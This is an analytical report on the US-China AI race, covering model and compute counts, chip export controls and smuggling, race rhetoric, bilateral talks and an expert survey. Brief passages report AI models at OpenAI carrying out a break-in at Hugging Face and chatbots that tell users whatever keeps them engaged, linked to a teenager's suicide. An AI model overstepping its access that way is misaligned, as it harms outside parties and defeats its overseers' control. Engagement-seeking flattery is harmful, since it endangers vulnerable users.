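American developers released 104 notable language models in 2025, compared with 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from Britain, according to Epoch data in a report by the bank MUFG (2026). Stanford University's AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026) summarises it, counted only 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. Deciding which models are notable takes judgement, but in both counts the ratio of American to Chinese models is about five to three. In Segal's figures for 2024, it was nearly three to one.

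The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent.

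The Chinese figures are uncertain. The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips, which might add another 3 percent of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, since outsiders can verify only some of them. But only a huge hidden stock of chips would close a gap of this size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

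Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion, more than twice the 2024 figure, according to the latest AI Index. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Brookings, a think tank in Washington. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to spend on their next models.

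Chinese developers have much less money and far fewer chips, so part of their success must come from skill. The AI Index attributes 41 percent of top AI papers to China. Segal's figure that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers is harder to interpret, because it is based on where people studied, and some now work for American companies.

### What the chip controls restrict

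Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. It later added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The chip rules depend mainly on "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold has been 4,800 since 2023. Two Nvidia chips fall on either side of it:

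- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the export limit. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of the chips by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require licences to export them. The US government reversed this policy three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), but China then restricted imports of the chip.

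In 2026 the US government began to consider licences to export Nvidia's much stronger H200 chip to China. Sellers must certify that these exports will not reduce supply for American customers, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

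China let in the first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China although it had American approval (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which limits imports even when Washington allows them.

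### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling has supplied China with far more computing power than the licensed H200 sales of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its AI compute. The figure could plausibly be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations into missing chips, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold, which gave 700,000. The similar results are reassuring, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade statistics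 provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. American rules generally allow this, subject to checks on the customer and the intended use. Figures for chips inside China therefore understate the computing power available to Chinese developers.

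### The effect of the controls

The controls clearly limit China's own chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Nvidia would produce about 99 times as much compute.

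The effect of the chip export controls on Chinese models is harder to establish. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, has said that the company could not simply add more compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. This is good evidence that the shortage changed how Moonshot works. But Chinese companies also have less money than American ones, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Epoch's record of the gap between American and Chinese models starts in 2023, when the controls were already in force, so it can't be used to compare the gap before and after they began.

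Supporters of the controls can point to the AI computing power China would gain without them. Three million H200s would give it more than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own supply chain, an effect that Brookings (2026) also describes. The food-delivery company Meituan has already trained a competitive model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Both sides may be right, since controls can slow Chinese developers for several years and leave them less dependent on American chips afterwards. A researcher interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School similarly says that American policy has slowed the leading Chinese developers but may harm American interests in the long run.

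The shortage of chips may matter more as AI does more of the work of building AI, because a company that uses thousands of AI systems as researchers needs chips to run them all. According to figures in Huxiu, OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, and Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1 percent. This could help explain why the gap widened in autumn 2026, but a few months of scores are not enough to confirm it.

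### Chinese models in American companies

American companies use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on November 20, 2026. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a tool for programmers. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The news site The Record summarised the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

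Fortune reports that Cursor's maker used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, and that DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Companies can use these models without sending data to China, but they still rely on software whose training nobody in the company observed. For that reason, the chairs' concern is more reasonable for a power grid than for a restaurant app.

The price advantage behind this trend has weakened. In Artificial Analysis's tests in December, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Companies that chose Chinese models only for their price may switch back, but closed models are not an equal substitute for companies that want to modify a model or run it on their own computers.

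### Several races at once

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, argued in testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole focus less on building the most capable model than on making models efficient, getting AI adopted, and integrating it into the physical world, such as in robots and factories (Chan, 2026). If AI spreads through the economy like earlier technologies, a country could lead in models and still gain less from them than its rivals.

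Chinese developers did much with few chips, but the December prices suggest that they have no general lead in efficiency. The AI Index puts China ahead in robots. Vision of Humanity's comparison of AI adoption by industrial firms favours China by about two to one. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. That survey covers all kinds of business, so it doesn't show that European factories are behind American ones. American companies earn far more from AI, but revenue leaves out the many users of open-weight models who pay the developers nothing.

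Gul notes that three companies dominate frontier AI in the United States, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. A single ranking of chatbots can miss some of these companies' successes. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use many companies' models. ByteDance makes one of the most capable video generators.

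Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about trying to build AGI, so others might do the same if they had more compute. Which measure matters also depends on whether a small lead in models can grow into a decisive advantage.

### Is Europe a competitor?

The European Union is not yet a serious competitor at the frontier. According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5 percent of the world's AI compute in 2031, a third of China's share.

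The Commission's plans would not change this by themselves. In November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe plans to build seven "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The four American companies planned to spend roughly twenty times as much in 2026 alone. An average gigafactory would cost a little over €4 billion, less than the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's centre at Horinger. European centres could get more computing power for their money by buying better chips, but each would still be much smaller than the largest American centres.

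They could still be large enough for companies and universities to adapt open-weight models, run them without depending on American cloud providers, and train specialised models. That would make Europe a stronger competitor in adoption than at the frontier. For now, its influence on frontier developers comes mainly from its market, its rules and ASML's machines.

### A small gap and the pressure on safeguards

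In several formal models, a closer race gives developers more reason to cut precautions. But with a lead of about eight months over China, an American developer could add a month of testing and still release its model well before a Chinese rival caught up.

Beliefs about the gap can create pressure even when they are wrong. After Kimi K3 appeared to have caught up in July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described growing pressure on American companies and a crossroads for American policy. Yet OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work in July and again in August, and it tightened its monitoring. Its models' attack on Hugging Face explains these decisions better than anything that happened in China, but they show that a company can become more careful while a rival seems to be closing in. OpenAI might have stopped for longer without Kimi K3.

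Politicians can also cite a lead as a reason to move fast, as Trump did in September. If having a lead and losing it are both reasons to hurry, the size of the gap explains little about the policy.

Stronger safeguards can make the gap look smaller. scaling01 suspects that Chinese developers seemed to catch up in July largely because American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger systems.

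## What governments and companies say they are racing for

If China were eight months behind, it would matter a great deal in a race to AGI but very little in a race to put AI into factories and hospitals. The most alarming view in Washington is that China wants to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world permanently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied talk of an AI race since 2018, calls this a "dangerous fiction". China's published plans mostly support his view, but the heads of several leading Chinese AI companies say openly that they want AGI.

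### How race talk spread

On November 13, 2017, Eric Schmidt told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. China's State Council had set targets for the same three years in its AI plan that July. Schmidt was wrong about 2025, at least for the most capable models. His speech is the first entry in the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of American talk of an AI race through September 2023.

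Schmidt's name appears in eight of the timeline's 50 entries, and about as many entries concern antitrust law. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, responded to worries about the size of American technology companies by saying that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. In 2021, 12 former security officials warned in a public letter that antitrust law could help China get ahead, and within a week the press revealed their ties to large technology companies.

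Companies therefore used the argument early, and for purposes that had little to do with AI safety. But the institute chose its entries to illustrate that pattern, so they are not evidence of how often lobbyists used other arguments or whether this one changed any votes. Some entries also fit the pattern poorly. For example, the senators who objected in 2022 to Apple's plan to buy Chinese memory chips may just have been worried about users' security.

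Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* continues this history to 2026. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, so it is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The article discloses this and reports that the foundation also funded two research groups that shaped President Biden's policy on China. It is most credible on those groups' role, where it criticises its own funder's circle. Its claims about companies that oppose safety rules deserve more caution, because those companies are opponents of that circle.

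According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Defence contractors also warned about China while asking for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI, one of those contractors, won a $249 million deal in 2022. The warnings may still have been true, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

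OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in arguments for faster construction of data centres, more government purchases and looser copyright rules on training data. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race brings American AI companies government patronage, which benefits them more than being left alone would.

Competition with China is used to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants to stay ahead of China by withholding chips, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Invoking China does not always get a policy passed. The Senate almost unanimously rejected the ban on state AI rules, although its supporters had cited competition with China. A fellow at the think tank New America exaggerated in telling Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it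 done.

### AGI or market share

Under Biden, the goal became stopping China from reaching AGI first. Transformer describes three beliefs that spread among officials after ChatGPT came out: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. Anyone who holds all three has a strong reason to restrict China's supply of chips. But the Biden administration introduced its main chip controls a month before ChatGPT's release, citing the chips' military uses, so these beliefs explain the later tightening better than the original decision.

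In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note.

Several of Donald Trump's advisers had a different goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Models have improved so much since then that his claim was at best premature. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. He therefore preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to Chinese AI running on Chinese ones. The government's decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China fits his definition of winning but makes little sense under Biden's.

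Trump has not settled on either goal. He has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" without explaining what winning would involve. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the two discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article adds that his government had tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the meeting.

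Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* compares the AI race with earlier ones. The United States could tell when it had built an atomic bomb or put a man on the Moon, but no two companies agree on what it would mean for AI to be smarter than people. The article concludes that the race is a "convenient fiction". That goes too far, because carmakers have competed for a century without a finish line. But the lack of one is a practical problem, because a government cannot tell when it would be safe to slow down if it doesn't know what winning is.

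### What Chinese plans say

China's 2017 plan appeared nine months after the Obama administration published a strategy for AI research. The Chinese plan presented AI as a source of national strength and security, and called for military and civilian researchers to share their work. But its numerical targets were for the size of China's AI industry.

The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is the fullest statement of China's current AI policy. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The targets for take-up of new smart devices and AI agents are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer points out that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

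China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". How much that commits China to depends partly on how 通用人工智能 is translated. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" in the sense of "for general use". Chinese writers use the whole term for AGI, but it can also describe AI that is useful for many purposes, which is close to what the EU's AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. An American who reads "AGI" in a translation of the plan may picture a system that can replace scientists, while the official who wrote it may have meant a chatbot that can also do accounting.

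China's main economic planning body compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world as they came into wide use. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals within about five years. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI by the American method would require.

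### The case that China seeks AGI

The evidence on the other side is better than the phrase "dangerous fiction" suggests. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, China's Politburo, the Party's leading body, said the country should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 and to preventing its risks. The term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", but on either reading the leaders had at least noticed the new kind of model.

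Company leaders have been much clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has repeatedly said that his company's goal is AGI. Both the premier and Xi invited him to meetings in early 2025. That September, Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence. The Chinese term for superintelligence has no everyday second meaning, so his statement cannot be attributed to an ambiguous translation.

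Alibaba has also backed its statements with money. In 2025 it committed more than $53 billion to cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu later said it would spend more. Transformer contrasts Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI with the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, but Alibaba would have been a fairer comparison. Even so, Alibaba's commitment averages about $18 billion a year, less than 3 percent of what the four largest American spenders planned for 2026. Much of the money will also pay for the ordinary cloud services that Alibaba sells, and promising superintelligence may help it sell more of them.

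The usual argument that China is not racing for AGI is also flawed because it compares the Chinese government's plans with American companies' ambitions. In the United States, the push for AGI comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the White House's plan is largely about infrastructure, adoption and exports. If American companies can race for AGI without a government programme, Chinese companies can too.

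Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao both think that AGI needs a body with which to act in the physical world. Their disagreement is about how to reach AGI, and Zhu is pursuing it himself as head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

Finally, a secret programme would not appear in public plans. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but they add the qualification "at any rate in public". A plan that omits AGI can be only weak evidence that no secret programme exists. As a made-up example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret AGI programme. Suppose also that a government with such a programme would leave AGI out of its main plan 90 percent of the time, and a government without one 95 percent of the time. After reading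 a plan that omits AGI, the person should lower the estimate only to 19 percent.

The scattered state of China's computing power is stronger evidence against a secret programme than the wording of the AI+ Initiative, because a huge data centre is hard to hide from satellites and its chips have to come from somewhere. If a secret programme had a 60 percent chance of being detected by now, finding no sign of one should lower an initial 20 percent estimate that one exists to about 9 percent. This evidence applies only to a programme that needs vast numbers of chips, and China's computing power could become less scattered within a year or two.

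The most defensible reading is that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, and that the government tolerates this and supports part of the work but has not made AGI a national project. American claims that China is racing for a decisive advantage go well beyond this reading.

### China's proposed export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but could still serve foreign users through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect,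 companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

One argument against the existence of a race is that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, as Rendall and colleagues observe. The draft weakens this argument because China is now moving some way towards such controls. A government that regarded AI as just another industry would have less reason to restrict what it exports.

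But the exemptions are hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage, because a country that expected its best models to decide the balance of power would not make it easier to give them away. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would also give Beijing something to trade for American chips. All three motives could be at work, and how officials handle the first licences for strong open-weight models will be better evidence of them than the draft.

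### Official talks

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI under two American presidents, with modest results:

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Agreement to start official talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | One round of talks, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
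| May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start new talks |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators, United States | First AI talks under Trump |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The first talks suffered from mismatched delegations. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The new talks grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they began during the eighth round and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks for the American side. This arrangement involves people who can make a deal, but it also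 means that either side could withhold cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on other issues, such as tariffs and chips.

The United States and China use different names for their dialogue on AI. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly due to Trump's dislike of the word "AI", but it could make it harder for officials to agree on which systems they are discussing.

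In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the most useful result so far, because each side could learn how the other checks for danger without revealing its own best models. The incident channel is less developed. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nobody outside the two governments knows, for example, whether another case like the break-in at Hugging Face would oblige Washington to warn Beijing.

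Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on television, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is broader than the one in Lima, since it covers all military decisions that use AI. It is also vaguer, since a person is involved in the decision whether they approve a computer's list of targets in a few seconds or spend a day checking it. Neither government has announced a way to verify what the other's forces do.

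At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

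### How China might respond to a Western slowdown

In a September essay calling for the AI industry to slow down, Dario Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* argued that Amodei and his American opponents both wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

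They had some grounds for suspicion, since a plan that slows everyone while cutting off China's supply of chips would preserve the American lead. Amodei combines the two because a lead gives American companies time to be careful, but a Chinese official has no reason to find that attractive.

Chinese advisers repeated the refusal at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao does not speak for the government, but his position is compatible with Xi's call for coordination. China appears willing to cooperate against particular dangers but not to accept a general slowdown.

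A follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model also refuses to slow down until it has caught up, so China's refusal today is weak evidence of what it would do if it caught up. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. It might last longer, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to learn from. American companies could use part of that time for safety work without falling behind, but they would have to trust that China would slow down afterwards.

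Tighter chip controls could make an agreement less likely. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators generally agree that further American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Self-sufficient companies would have less to lose by refusing an agreement later.

### Can talk of a race cause one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which he wrote with the philosopher Stephen Cave. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of running one and of someone winning it. They argued that talk alone could do harm by creating fear, making cooperation look naive and discouraging the slow discussions needed for safety. It could also start a real race if each side came to believe the other was already racing.

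Whether that can happen depends on which game the two countries are in. Talk changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can decide the result of a trust dilemma. Suppose a state will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If speeches and newspapers lower its estimate of that chance from 60 to 40 percent, it switches from restraint to racing, even though the technology has not changed. Under Katzke and Futerman's original payoffs, the state holds back as long as it puts the chance above one in nine, so the same speeches have no effect.

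The Cold War offers a partial precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence believed that the Soviets had no more than about 25 long-range missile launchers, and the United States was ahead. It still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had built more long-range missiles than the Americans had. The false belief that the United States was behind may have helped to create a real missile race. But the two countries were already armed enemies, and the Cuban missile crisis also gave Moscow a reason to build more missiles.

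In AI, the best evidence that talk of a race affects China is an anecdote. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the White House plan, which refers to a "race to achieve global dominance", made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. Transformer got the story from an American researcher who is critical of race talk. It is believable, since American advocates of safeguards have the same trouble when someone mentions China, but it doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed.

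China's push to make its own chips is a clearer reaction to the United States, but the export controls caused it, and would have done so even if no official had ever used the word "race". Critics of race talk sometimes confuse the effects of the language with the effects of the controls. If the controls stayed the same, softer language would probably not reassure Beijing.

So far the prediction has mostly failed on its most important point. Americans warned for years about a Chinese AGI project, a congressional advisory body proposed an American one, and the White House released a plan for global dominance. China responded with the AI+ Initiative, which is about adopting AI. Some of the talk also comes from China, which called AI a focus of international competition four months before Schmidt's speech. Asia Times describes Chinese state media boasting in 2026 that Beijing was gaining the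 upper hand. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that "US-associated actors" almost entirely built the story applies only to the narrower idea that China is racing for superintelligence and permanent dominance. The claim is largely right about where that idea came from, though Wu's statements now provide some real evidence for it.

Other researchers at Cambridge have taken up the warning. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces a collection of essays that argue against the idea of a contest only one side can win. Its contributors say the idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because believing it can make it true, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. This claim, which is about the future as well as the past, currently lacks evidence. A change would show first in China's computing power.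 If the Chinese government began to gather chips for a single project soon after the United States had started one, that would support the claim.

The mechanism is easier to see among American companies. If OpenAI's staff expect the same of Anthropic that Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic expected of their competitors, each company's haste confirms the other's belief, even without competition from China.

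## Surveys of experts and the public

Researchers who specialise in AI competition rate it among the most serious risks from AI, and most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. Both findings are better evidence of what people believe than of whether rivalry causes harm, because few respondents have seen a company decide how long to test a model.

### A panel of 272 experts

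For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This should resolve disagreements caused by misunderstanding and leave the real ones. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

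To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers wrote to people they knew of from conferences, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let anyone apply. They could track responses only for the first two groups, in which 163 of 826 people completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Of those who gave a region, 79 percent were from Europe or North America and 8 percent from Asia. Only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company.

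Some of the people involved in the survey have also worked on research about the AI race. Stephen Cave, who warned with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018 about talk of a race, took part in the survey. Ó hÉigeartaigh and The Anh Han, who helped run the AI race experiment, are among the paper's nearly 200 co-authors, many of whom were also on the panel. Their views are informed but don't independently confirm their own work.

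### How the experts rated competition

The survey defined "competitive dynamics" as AI developers or "state-like actors" racing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". This definition assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, which is what critics of the race want to prove. An expert who thought that competition left safeguards intact could express this only by predicting little harm. The definition also combines companies with states, so the ratings cannot show whether the experts worried more about OpenAI and Anthropic or about Washington and Beijing.

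Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Substantial harm (3) could mean up to 99 deaths, and severe harm (4) up to a million. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An expert who put 15 points on minor harm, 35 on substantial, 35 on severe and 15 on catastrophic would give an average severity of

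0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.5.

That is close to the panel's result for competitive dynamics. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
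| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Competition ties for first on severity, but the differences are tiny, and it ranks fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew well, so at most 68 people rated competitive dynamics. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not in the top five, so at most about 22 percent picked it. Specialists may understand the danger better than their colleagues, or they may have become specialists because they already feared it.

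The 16.6 percent estimate includes catastrophes far less severe than mass death. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe on this scale, though it is less than a sixth of what the four largest American spenders planned to invest in 2026. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but at least one of them used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts on a subject often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

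The survey does not show that experts agree about competition. For questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90 percent of answers falling within one point of the median. They set no such test for severity, and on many risks the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the averages, not the spread of the experts' answers.

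The experts' estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition falls by more than half if organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The survey did not specify these efforts, so each expert had to imagine their own. The scenario also assumes away part of the problem, because the main fear about a race is that it stops companies and governments from making such efforts. The lower estimate therefore does not necessarily mean that experts consider the problem unusually easy to reduce.

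### The experts' reasons

Saeri and colleagues published a few expert comments on each risk, which illustrate the arguments but do not show how many experts accepted them. One expert expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable, as carmakers and chemical companies had done with their products. The expert thought the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner might take everything. Another changed their scores after reading the other comments and concluding that competition could lead to very severe harm through neglected safety work, hurried deployment or the reckless pursuit of AI that improves itself. A third said that companies in a race lobby governments for weaker rules.

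A fourth expert said competition had led to chatbots that tell users whatever keeps them talking, and cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. That is competition for customers' attention, which has little to do with China or superintelligence. The experts were therefore giving a single number for quite different dangers.

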